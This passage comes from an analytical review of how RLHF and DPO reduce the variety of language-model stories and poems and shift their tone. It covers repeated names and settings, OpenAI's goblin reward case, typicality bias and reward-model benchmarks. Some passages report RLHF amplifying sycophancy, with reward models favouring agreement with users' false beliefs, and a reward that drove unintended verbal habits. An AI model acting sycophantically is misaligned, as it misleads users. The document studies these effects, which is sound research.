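| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tülu 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests and never the most pleasant one. One of its poems about coffee begins with "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine" and ends with a command to the brain to wake up. The Tülu model's poem mentions a rich aroma, the dawn and "a soothing friend". If all three models were equally likely to win, the base model would win all four contests for originality about once in 81 attempts, so the result is probably not luck, though four contests are very few.

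Readers tended to prefer more pleasant poems (a rank correlation of 0.34), but their preferences were almost unrelated to originality (−0.08). The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, yet one of them was the overall favorite in its contest. A base model might therefore suit a poet willing to read fifteen poems to find one good one, but disappoint someone who asks for a single poem.

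A model can be original without being varied. A contest judges poems one at a time, so a model could win with five copies of the same strange poem. But the random-number task in the same study connects originality and variety. When West and Potts asked for a random integer from 0 to 10, the tuned models chose 7 far too often. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. Tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing favorite, much as GPT-4's film plots exaggerated filmmakers' preference for a fall followed by a recovery.

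### A million poems

Models might still be capable of the variety that their usual answers lack. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) argue this in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, using the largest collection so far. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had each of 19 models write a prompt for every combination, so that no single wording would bias the results. Sixteen tuned models then answered all the prompts, producing more than 1.1 million poems.

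The models' poems often repeat the same words and phrases. Every model uses the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and Mistral's small Ministral models begin 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Some words are typical of one company's models. "Plea" appears in between 26% and 53% of poems by Google's Gemma models and in no more than 2% of any other model's. Models from different companies also share phrases and titles. Given the same request for a haiku about incarceration, an Olmo model began with "Cold stone walls confine" and a Llama model with "Cold steel walls confine". More than 20,000 titles came from at least two models, and 11 models produced a poem called "The Weight of Light". This overlap resembles the shared lighthouses in fiction, and it means that switching to another company's model may bring less variety than a user would expect.

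However, the models also use many rare words and rhymes. Even the smallest Qwen model produced 9,817 different rhyming pairs, and the largest Gemma model produced 20,077. The most common 1% of pairs, about 100 to 200 per model, account for 31% to 50% of the rhymes, compared with 12% in 1,442 published human poems. Matthews and Hamilton therefore call the models lazy, because they "can produce diverse content, yet they avoid doing so". In a 2024 study, Hamilton had concluded more harshly that collapsed models "become unable to assume a multiplicity of perspectives".

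The gap between 12% and 31–50% is probably exaggerated. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger collection contains more rare rhyme pairs. This makes the top 1% of pairs a longer list, which tends to cover a larger share of the rhymes. Matthews and Hamilton warn that the human collection is far smaller, has a different balance of forms and topics, and contains only published work.

The evidence for hidden ability also has a weakness. A model that answers 70,000 prompts on subjects from romance to prison will use many words because the subjects vary, which doesn't show that it would write 50 different poems from one prompt. Matthews and Hamilton also say that the models approach human diversity when a prompt is especially rare or unusual, but they report no separate test of such prompts. They included no base models, so their results don't show how much of the repetition came from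 tuning.

### Two weaker signs of surviving variety

Karouzos and colleagues found that the tuned models' stories remained logically distinct. They used a classifier that compares sentences from two texts and labels whether one implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. A score of 0 means the texts imply each other, 1 means they are unrelated, and a higher score means they tend to contradict each other. On story prompts, the base model scored 1.16, the final Think model 1.12 and the final Instruct model 1.02.

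The scores hardly fell, but they are weak evidence that the plots differ. For example, in GPT-4's continuations of the Kafka story, the classifier would treat one where a policeman sends the man left as different from one where he sends him right, although the event is the same.

Wagner and colleagues provide indirect evidence from detective stories. If a model kept using the same solution, readers of its earlier stories should find the next culprit easier to guess. Their simulated readers did improve as they saw more of a model's stories, but they had much of their advantage before seeing any. This counts against the extreme case in which a model writes one mystery over and over. However, Wagner and colleagues think the early advantage comes from familiarity with how the model generates stories, and a simulated reader with that familiarity may already share the writer's habits. The study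 also had only about ten stories from each model.

### Rare or gone?

Suppose that the main character's rival is killed in 1 out of 20 stories from a base model and 1 out of 2,000 from the tuned model. Both models can write the scene, but it has nearly disappeared from the tuned model's default output. A user would need about 20 attempts on average to get it from the base model and about 2,000 from the tuned one.

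Most studies of fiction use samples too small to distinguish a rare event from one that never happens. If an event doesn't occur in 100 independent samples, as with the refusal in Kafka's ending, its true probability could still be as high as 3%, by the usual 95% standard. With 16 stories, it could be as high as 17%. Generating text on a very large scale, as Matthews and Hamilton do, helps with this problem, but nobody has yet done so with base and tuned versions of the same model writing stories from the same prompt.

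Peeperkorn and colleagues gave the tuned models the same story ideas both as chat messages and as plain text to continue. The models wrote more varied stories from the plain text, though still less varied than the base model's. The chat format therefore accounts for part of the loss of variety that users see. Changes to sampling and training can recover more of it, but they have drawbacks.

It is less clear that unusual prompts help. In the 2024 study, gpt-3.5-turbo returned to the same names and tropes even when the author's ethnicity, education or gender changed. Jung and colleagues gave GPT-5 hopeful and cynical roles, which changed its plans but did not make them more varied. A person who writes 50 unusual prompts may well get 50 different stories, but much of that variety will come from the prompts.

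## Why would tuning change plots that nobody asked it to change?

A model can pick up a storytelling habit that nobody meant to reward. Raters only need to slightly prefer stories with that habit, or with another quality that often accompanies it, because preference tuning can turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. The size of this effect follows from the training objective.

### From a slight preference to a strong default

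For each prompt, RLHF looks for the model that scores highest on

average reward − β × KL(tuned model ‖ reference model).

The reference model is the model this stage of training starts from, usually the SFT model. The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. If π(y) and π_ref(y) are the probabilities that the tuned and reference models give to a story y, the KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the tuned model's stories. DPO derives from the same objective, as Song explains in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026).

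Now imagine moving a small amount of probability from one story to another. If the model is already the best possible one, no such move can raise its score, so the quantity

r(y) − β × ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))

must be the same for every story, where r(y) is the story's reward. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Each story keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

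Suppose half of the starting model's stories end hopefully and half bleakly, and raters pick the hopeful one in 60% of pairs. Reward models are usually based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the log odds of winning a comparison equal the difference in reward. The odds here are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so a hopeful ending gets ln 1.5, or about 0.41, more reward than a bleak one. After tuning, the odds of a hopeful ending are 1.5 raised to the power 1/β.

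| β | Odds of a hopeful ending | Share of hopeful endings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

The model reproduces the raters' split when β is 1, but when β is 0.1, bleak endings almost disappear, even though raters chose them 40% of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives the same result for any two options and reports that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the lower value is the realistic one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty at all, the best model would give only the majority's choice.

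If raters picked the hopeful ending only 52% of the time, its share of stories would still rise from 50% to 69% at a β of 0.1. Tuning can also make a rare ending common. If only 1% of the starting model's stories ended hopefully, the original 60% preference would raise that share to 37%.

The same calculation produces both a shift and a loss of variety. In a small example from fiction, Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO and asked it for 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The stories kept repeating the doctor's name, gender and relationship to the patient. In one, Dr. Amelia's ailing father makes a "miraculous recovery". These details varied more when they trained the same model on the same raters' choices but changed the penalty to allow more variety, so the training objective must have caused at least some of the repetition.

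### What the calculation assumes

The formula describes the best possible model under the objective. Real training has a limited number of examples and steps and stops well before reaching that model, so we should expect the true shift to be smaller than in the table. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward gives the same result as halving β.

The example assumes that the 60% reflects taste, but it could have different causes. Perhaps 60% of raters consistently like hopeful endings and 40% consistently like bleak ones, or perhaps all of them are nearly indifferent and choose almost at random. The formula gives the same answer in both cases. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the dataset they used, and that much of the disagreement is probably noise. If the noise consists of mistakes, amplifying the majority's choice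 removes them, which is useful when a question has a right answer. But a bleak ending isn't a mistake, so in fiction the same process removes an option.

The formula also doesn't cover SFT, which involves no comparisons. In the Olmo models, much of the change in tone and most of the loss of variety in fiction happened during SFT. Amplification could still be indirectly responsible, because Olmo's SFT examples came largely from other companies' tuned models. A model that imitates their stories would reproduce whatever their preference tuning had exaggerated.

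Finally, the example assumes that a story's reward depends only on whether its ending is hopeful or bleak. In practice the reward depends on the story's prose, length and many other qualities, and the ending may matter only because it is correlated with them.

### Traits that accompany what raters reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result that covers this case. For any trait, such as a hopeful ending, the change in its frequency at the optimum is

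Cov(trait, exp(r / β)) / average of exp(r / β),

where both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. (Their own β is the reciprocal of the one here.) The trait becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, that is, when answers with the trait tend to have larger values of exp(r / β). It makes no difference whether raters cared about the trait or noticed it.

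An invented example shows how tuning for clean prose could also change plots. A model writes 50 hopeful and 50 bleak stories, and raters care only about clean prose. Thirty of the hopeful stories have clean prose, but only 20 of the bleak ones do, perhaps because the model learned its bleak endings from messier sources. If raters prefer clean prose in 60% of pairs and β is 0.1, tuning raises the share of stories with clean prose from 50% to 98%. The share with hopeful endings also rises, from 50% to about 60%.

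The side effect is much weaker than the main one. Hopeful endings can't exceed 60%, however strong the training is, because that is their share among the cleanly written stories. This association could therefore explain a moderate drift toward hope. But a model that almost never ends a story badly would require either a direct preference for hope or a very close association between hope and something else that raters like.

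With a small β, the highest-scoring stories count for far more than average ones, which can also reverse the result. If most bleak endings earned mediocre rewards but a few earned exceptional ones, those few could outweigh the rest and make bleak endings more common. Shapira and colleagues raise this possibility for sycophancy, the subject of their experiments. They found that reward models often scored agreement with a user's false belief above correction, and that this gap predicted which way behavior moved. They didn't test stories, so the theorem shows what to measure in fiction but not what the measurements would be.

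### A preference for the familiar

Rewards for particular traits don't explain why a model would settle on one of many equally good stories. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that two answers with the same reward keep their original relative probability. If the starting model sets twice as many stories in lighthouses as in bakeries, and raters like both equally, the tuned model will do the same, whatever the value of β.

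Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters don't in fact like both equally. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge familiar and easily processed text as truer and better. If raters do this too, a more familiar answer will earn a slightly higher reward than an equally good but unusual one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

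r(y) = quality(y) + α × ln π_ref(y) + noise,

using the log probability under a base model as a stand-in for familiarity. Putting this into the earlier formula gives

π(y) proportional to π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y) / β).

Among stories of equal quality, the starting probabilities now have an exponent above 1, so common stories become more common and rare ones rarer. If a model sets 10% of its stories in a lighthouse and 1% in each of 90 other places, an exponent of 2 raises the lighthouse's share to 53%, and an exponent of 3 raises it to 92%. The lighthouse gains because people in this example prefer what they recognize and it was already the most common setting, not because anyone prefers lighthouses to other places.

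To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and computed each answer's average log probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both far from zero. A gap of one standard deviation in probability raised an answer's odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%.

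They then took 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and checked how often five smaller base models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability than the other answer. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no bias. Most are clearly above chance, but the lowest could be due to chance. The datasets are also mixed evidence about people's preferences, because GPT-4 made the judgments in one and another combines human and machine labels.

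We can't put Zhang and colleagues' estimate of α directly into the exponent, because they fitted it to the average log probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole text. For a story of 500 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average corresponds to about 0.001 on the total, so with β at 0.1 the exponent would be about 1.01, not 6.7. The bias could still have a large effect, because long texts differ widely in total log probability. If we put the measured odds into the first formula, an advantage of 1.42 to 1 becomes 1.42 to the tenth power, or about 33 to 1.

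There are two better reasons to hesitate before applying this to plots. First, answers matched on correctness can still differ in clarity and organization, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be a preference for good writing. Second, a per-token average mostly reflects wording. Whether the farmer's daughter drowns or survives may depend on a few words out of several hundred, which would hardly change the average. The evidence that raters favor familiar phrasing is fairly good, but it supports a preference for familiar plots only indirectly, since none of the five datasets is a collection of stories.

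### Tracing Elias through the training data

The lighthouse stories are hard to explain by familiarity. If tuning only exaggerated what is common in human writing, we would expect common names and settings, but Elias is neither common in fiction nor an obvious choice. Hamilton and Mimno looked for where the name came from.

The researchers had GPT-5.4-nano extract the character names, settings and professions from all 20,000 stories, and kept the words that at least half of the models used. Using a statistical method for finding breaks in a series, they identified a core of 11 words: Elias, Mara, Elara, keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor, conductor and lighthouse. At least one of these words appears in 88.3% of the stories, and "lighthouse" appears in 51.2%. Adding the next 50 words raises the coverage to 98%.

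Hamilton and Mimno then counted the core words in published novels and in the data used to train Olmo 3. The table gives some of their results per million words.

| Word | Generated stories | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| Lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
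| Clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The names are more common in the post-training fiction than in the novels or the web fiction, but far rarer than in the generated stories. Amateur stories on Reddit have rates similar to the novels'. Within post-training, the share of stories with at least one core word rises from stage to stage.

| Stage | Share with a core word | Stories with a core word | All stories in the data |
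|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.0% | 2,092 | 68,674 |
| DPO | 8.0% | 548 | 6,876 |
| RL | 10.9% | 370 | 3,408 |

Across all three stages the share is 3.8%, or about 3,000 stories. Amplification could in principle close the gap between 3.8% and 88.3%. For a model that started out using the core words in 3.8% of its stories, the formula would reach 88.3% at a β of 0.1 if raters chose stories with those words just 63% of the time.

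That calculation shows only that the numbers are possible. The rise from 3.0% to 10.9% is a correlation between the type of training data and the words in it, and several things besides a preference could produce it. For the DPO data, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. If the rejected stories contain just as many lighthouses, DPO would not have trained the model to write more of them. The preferred answers also came largely from other tuned models, which may already overuse lighthouses. In that case, the lighthouses in the data and in the output would share a cause.

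The stages also differ in what people asked for. About 59,000 of the post-training stories derive from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and only 2.6% of these contain a core word, compared with 20.4% in one dataset of instruction-following exercises. Many of the WildChat stories are fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. When a user requests a story about a famous cartoon character, the name is already set, so the model can't choose Elias. The relevant figure would be the share of core words among stories whose prompts left the name and setting open, and that could be much higher than 3.8%. If so, the influence of a few thousand examples may be less disproportionate than it seems.

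Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, both of which they found in the post-training stories, and toward the "safest" samples. A story about a solitary lighthouse keeper is unlikely to involve either, but the same is true of a story about a plumber or a geography teacher, so safety alone can't explain why the models write about this particular job. They leave the idea to future work, and so far no one has tested it by retraining a model without those post-training stories.

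*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) later described the result more strongly, as "an end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to the training documents it came from. The original study located documents that contain the pattern, which is a useful first step, but it did not establish that those documents produced it.

### Goblins at OpenAI

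Developers can examine the rewards they use in tuning, but outside researchers usually can't. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare account of a company tracing a model's verbal habit to a reward it had set up for another purpose.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increases seemed harmless until GPT-5.4, when use of both words rose again. This time OpenAI found that the words were concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. That setting produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

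The instructions alone might have explained this, so OpenAI examined the rewards used in training. It compared outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This is the kind of association in Shapira and colleagues' theorem. OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness, but some playful answers mentioned goblins, so it ended up rewarding goblins too.

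OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was given the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more common under those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. The company says the habit could spread further when the model's outputs go into later SFT data and the next model learns to imitate them. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

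This evidence is stronger than the lighthouse counts because OpenAI compared answers to the same task and measured the reward itself. It is still not a complete experiment, because the company withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the training data, and doesn't report a run in which only the reward changed. The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the reward was higher for creature words, not the size of the difference.

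The case shows that rewarding a broad quality can also reinforce an incidental feature, that the feature can spread to situations where no one rewarded it, and that a company can miss this through several releases. Rewarding warm, supportive answers could plausibly lead a model to end stories with a reconciliation through a similar process.

The goblin case doesn't show that tuning has changed plots in the same way. "Goblin" is one word, and a model can add it to almost any paragraph without changing anything else. A hopeful ending occurs once per story and depends on earlier events that prepare for it, so training might be less likely to promote one by accident. On the other hand, raters are more likely to notice how a story ends than which creature appears in a metaphor, so a direct preference for certain endings could be stronger. The goblin case also doesn't indicate whether tuning would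 make stories happier or sadder. The goblins were easy to find because anyone can search for a word. An equally large change in the endings written by OpenAI's models could have happened without any employee noticing it.

### Did the stories come from pretraining?

The main rival explanation is that models repeat the conventions of the human writing in their pretraining data. Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026), in *The Storyteller in the Model*, argue that models learn from human texts to use heroes, underdogs and a movement from tension to resolution, even outside fiction. They also suggest that models struggle to play villains because well-meaning characters dominate human writing, while others attribute this difficulty to safety training.

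Their paper reviews other studies and reports no new experiment. It also includes the serious objection that RLHF changes a model so thoroughly that we can't assume its habits come from the original texts. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) likewise proposes that models inherit narrative biases from pretraining, and describes the question as largely unstudied.

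In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to rate passages for features such as conflict, emotion, change of state and sensory detail. They applied the classifiers to about 13 million passages from Dolma, an open pretraining collection of 3 trillion tokens, and found that narrative features were spread very unevenly across sources, topics and formats. A developer who reduces the share of books or Reddit posts might therefore unintentionally change the kinds of stories a model learns from. Johnson and colleagues suggest that choices about pretraining data may contribute as much as preference tuning to the weaknesses of machine storytelling.

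But they didn't train any language models on different mixtures, so the suggestion is still a hypothesis. The passages are also only three sentences long, which is enough to show how much conflict a source contains but not whether the conflict ends well. The pretraining account of happy endings depends on how the conflict ends.

Better causal evidence exists for other behavior. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, three times with different random seeds. Models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases came more from pretraining than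 from the instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral trained on two common datasets gave the same result.

This supports pretraining as the source, although the experiment swapped SFT data, not preferences. Evidence on a related group of biases looks different. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* found that base models almost never follow a misleading cue, such as an answer suggested by the user. Their activations contain a faint trace of the tendency, and tuning makes that trace three to five times as strong. A behavior can therefore begin in pretraining but almost never appear until tuning strengthens it.

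### Selecting from what pretraining supplied

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) show how the two explanations can fit together. They pretrained small models from scratch on mathematics data that included solutions in up to three recognizable formats, two using computer code and one using ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, regardless of format. The models quickly came to use one format almost exclusively.

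Training did not always settle on the format that was most common at the start. In one model, 62% of the solutions initially followed one of the code formats and 28% the other, and training settled on the second. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data, the starting proportions hardly changed, but training settled on the first format and accuracy fell. A model with a billion parameters settled on ordinary language, where a smaller one trained on the same data had settled on code. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model preserved some of the other formats, as we would expect from the formula.

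If tuning affects stories the way it affects solutions to mathematics problems, pretraining supplies the range of plots and tuning selects among them, sometimes choosing one that was fairly rare. This would explain the lighthouses better than either account alone. The formula allows for both, since one factor is the starting probability and the other depends on the reward.

The accounts still make different predictions in their pure forms. The table takes hopeful endings as the example.

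| Experiment | Raters reward hope | Raters reward familiarity | Hope comes from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a model before and after preference tuning | Hopeful endings increase | The most common kind of ending increases, hopeful or not | Little change |
| Tune two base models on the same preferences | Both become more hopeful | Each moves toward its own most common ending | Each keeps its own share of hopeful endings |
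| Swap the preferred and rejected stories | Hopeful endings decrease | Unusual endings increase | Little change |

Existing results cover only parts of this table. The calmer tone that the large Olmo model acquired during DPO can't come from pretraining alone, because the checkpoints before and after DPO have the same pretraining. GPT-4 overuses a fall followed by a recovery, which is already the most common arc in films. This fits familiarity and a direct taste for recoveries equally well, and without GPT-4's base model we can't tell how much of the excess existed before tuning. Swapping the labels nearly eliminated sycophantic agreement in a small Olmo model, but no one has published the same experiment for endings.

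Researchers could run an easier test in the meantime. Under the formula, preference tuning changes the log odds between a hopeful ending and a bleak one by exactly their difference in reward divided by β. Researchers could therefore score matched pairs of endings with a model's SFT and DPO checkpoints and calculate the reward difference from the change in log odds. In the earlier invented example, the log odds rose by 13. With β at 0.1, that would imply a reward advantage of 1.3, equivalent to raters choosing the hopeful ending 79% of the time. If the change were close to zero across many pairs while both checkpoints already favored the hopeful endings, the explanation would have to lie in SFT or pretraining.

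## Did raters want these stories?

A model's default stories could have come about in four ways. Developers may have written down that they wanted such stories, told raters to favor them, or had raters who favored them without being told to. Or nobody wanted them, and the reward model learned to score them highly anyway. One of these can easily be true without the others. OpenAI, for example, wanted a playful personality but ended up rewarding mentions of goblins. Much of Olmo 3's preference data was made without raters, so we can't ask what its raters wanted.

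All four agreed in at least one case, because *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* set out to make fiction more positive. General assistants are harder to interpret because fiction is only a small part of what their raters judge.

### What developers wrote down

Ouyang and colleagues published a version of the instructions for InstructGPT's contractors, who had to judge whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. The examples of harmless behavior include treating people kindly and not writing sexual or violent content unless asked.

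These instructions don't tell raters to prefer happy endings or morals, but they could still have affected both. A bare request for a story never asks for violence, so a contractor comparing a story about a murder with one about a reconciliation had a reason to rate the murder story lower. The customer-assistant test may also favor pleasant stories, since few people want a customer assistant to disturb them. Anthropic gave its early raters even less guidance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the company mostly let them decide what counted as helpful or harmful, so any preference for hopeful stories in that data would have come from the raters.

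OpenAI and Anthropic now publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behavior. In the 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI asks for originality over predictable patterns in creative work, and wants the model to go beyond the expected answer when a request is as open as "write me a poem". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists moralizing when nobody asked and refusing to engage with fiction as failures of excessive caution.

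In their written guidance, OpenAI advises against predictable stories and Anthropic against unrequested lectures. Lecturing the user isn't quite the same as having a narrator state a moral, though. OpenAI's request for emotional resonance and deeper meaning may also work against its advice on predictability, since a model could try to supply them by having the narrator explain what the old house means.

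Neither document records what training rewarded. Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* and say that OpenAI is continually updating its systems to bring them closer to it. A current model that ends a story with a lesson may well be doing something its developer doesn't want.

### What a choice between two stories can't express

Raters who compare stories two at a time can't express a preference for variety, even if they want it. An editor who needs three stories for a magazine might slightly prefer one about a lighthouse to one about a bakery, and the bakery story to one about a prison. She would still much rather print all three than three lighthouse stories.

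Training raises the average score that stories get from the reward model. For that average to reflect the editor's wish, we would need

r(lighthouse) + r(bakery) + r(prison) > 3 × r(lighthouse).

But her choices between pairs make r(lighthouse) the largest of the three, so the left side can't be greater than the right. Three lighthouses get the higher score even though she answered every question honestly.

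The penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves some variety, but developers, not raters, set its strength. A rater who has read lighthouse stories all morning might start rejecting them out of boredom. The reward model would then learn to penalize lighthouses rather than repetition, and the language model would start repeating another setting, such as a bakery. To record a preference for variety, developers would have to show raters two batches of stories and ask which batch they prefer.

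A judge model preferred the final Olmo 3 models' stories to the base model's 97% of the time, even as those stories were becoming more alike. The judge saw only two stories at a time, so it couldn't see how similar the stories were as a group. People who ask for one story may be happy with it, but the similarity is a loss for those who ask every week or who read what many other people have generated.

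### What readers on Reddit chose

Companies rarely release their raters' choices between stories, so the best public evidence comes from other sources. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses a Reddit forum where many people write stories from the same prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. It has 43,827 pairs of stories for training reward models and 2,480 for testing them, and the story with more upvotes in each pair counts as the preferred one.

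Upvotes depend on more than taste, so Fein and colleagues kept only pairs in which each story had at least 10 upvotes and the gap was at least 25%. The winner also had to have been posted later, since an older story has had more time to collect votes. Even so, an upvote may reflect a joke, the hour of posting or the author's reputation.

To find out what the winning stories had in common, they trained a small network to pick out recurring differences between the stories in a pair. A language model then described each difference in words. The table gives some of the results. A positive coefficient means that having more of the feature than the other story was associated with winning.

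| Feature | Coefficient | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed inner thoughts and emotional self-reflection | +0.178 | 27% |
| Dialogue with wit, irony or dark humor | +0.139 | 12% |
| Warm depiction of close family relationships | +0.107 | 26% |
| Sustained first-person narration | −0.288 | 27% |
| Abrupt shift from despair to hope | −0.073 | 5% |
| Vivid pain, illness or death | −0.054 | 4% |

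Some of this resembles the tuned models' defaults. Readers rewarded family warmth and introspection and somewhat disliked vivid suffering. But they also disliked a sudden turn toward hope, which is roughly what GPT-4o added to the story of the drunken father. They may have objected to the suddenness rather than the hope.

These are weak correlations. A model using only these features correctly predicted 61% of held-out choices, where guessing would get 50%. Fein and colleagues also read 50 pairs and found that winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humor, while many losers felt dry. In one pair, the prompt was to make the reader cry in two sentences. The winner is about a bereaved man who thinks he will see the woman he lost only if he never wakes up, and the loser is about a first love who comes back. However, a bleak story has an obvious advantage when the goal is to make the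 reader cry.

### What reward models learned from the choices

Fein and colleagues' work also shows a reward model learning a preference that readers may not have had. In the data before balancing, readers chose the longer story in 65% of pairs. A reward model trained on that unbalanced data strongly preferred the longer story in most cases, so training had amplified a moderate tendency. The votes don't show whether readers liked length itself or the better-developed plots that longer stories had room for.

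With balanced data, the best reward models agreed with Reddit's voters 78% of the time. Models used as judges without special training did worse, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 73%, GPT-4.1 at 70%, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama at 58%. Training a reward model to write out its reasons before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%. These judges are older than today's best models, which might do better.

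Like human raters, judges get instructions. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts and kept whichever worked best for each family of models. One prompt lists "clever twists or satisfying conclusions" among the things Reddit users like, and another mentions "fulfilling conclusions". A developer who used such a prompt to produce training data would be asking for satisfying endings, perhaps without thinking of it as a decision about plot.

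The 78% applies to stories written by people. To test machine-written stories, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 people to compare the stories that the reward model ranked best and worst. People chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. That is a small margin between the best and worst of 64 stories, though Fein and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the reward model generalizes. Either the stories were too alike for the ranking to matter much, or what the reward model had learned applies poorly to machine-written stories.

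### StoryAlign and the preference for machine stories

Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) built a harder test in *STORYALIGN*. Each of its 1,133 items has a premise and four stories, one labeled the best, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.3% |
| Grok 3 | 62.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.8% |
| ArmoRM (best existing reward model) | 49.7% |
| QRM (worst existing reward model) | 14.9% |

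The last two are dedicated reward models. Xia and colleagues tested eight of these, and four scored below 25%. With this many items, QRM's score of 14.9% is very unlikely to be due to chance, so the model must consistently give higher scores to stories that the benchmark counts as worse.

Whether they really are worse depends on the labels, and models helped produce those labels. In 624 items, models wrote all four stories, and four other models scored them. The scoring models broadly agreed on 394 of these items, so annotators only checked the ranking and kept it if they couldn't decide. People ranked the stories themselves in the remaining 230 items, about a fifth of the whole test.

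Each of the other 509 items compared one human story from the Reddit forum with three by models. Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators to confirm it, then dropped 91 further items because the annotators were unsure. This was not a blind test. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) reviews evidence that people rate identical articles as less meaningful and competent when told that a machine wrote them.

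Xia and colleagues conclude that existing reward models tend to favor machine-written stories, because the models did much worse on items that included a human story. With one scoring method, accuracy was 94% on machine-only items and 54% on items with a human story. But models helped set the labels for the machine-only items, so the 94% partly reflects agreement between models. The 54% also shows a preference for human stories, since a judge that preferred machine stories would choose the human one less than 25% of the time. The conclusion is more plausible for the dedicated reward models, which scored much lower.

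Length could explain some of that. The stories in this test average about 3,000 words, while stories from the same forum average about 550 in LitBench, which leaves out very long ones. If the machine stories are much longer than the human ones, a reward model that scores longer stories higher will favor them whatever their plots are.

The test also cannot show whether judges like hopeful endings. For the machine-only items, the prompt told the models to finish with "an ambiguous but emotionally powerful conclusion", so those stories don't have the endings the models would have chosen by default.

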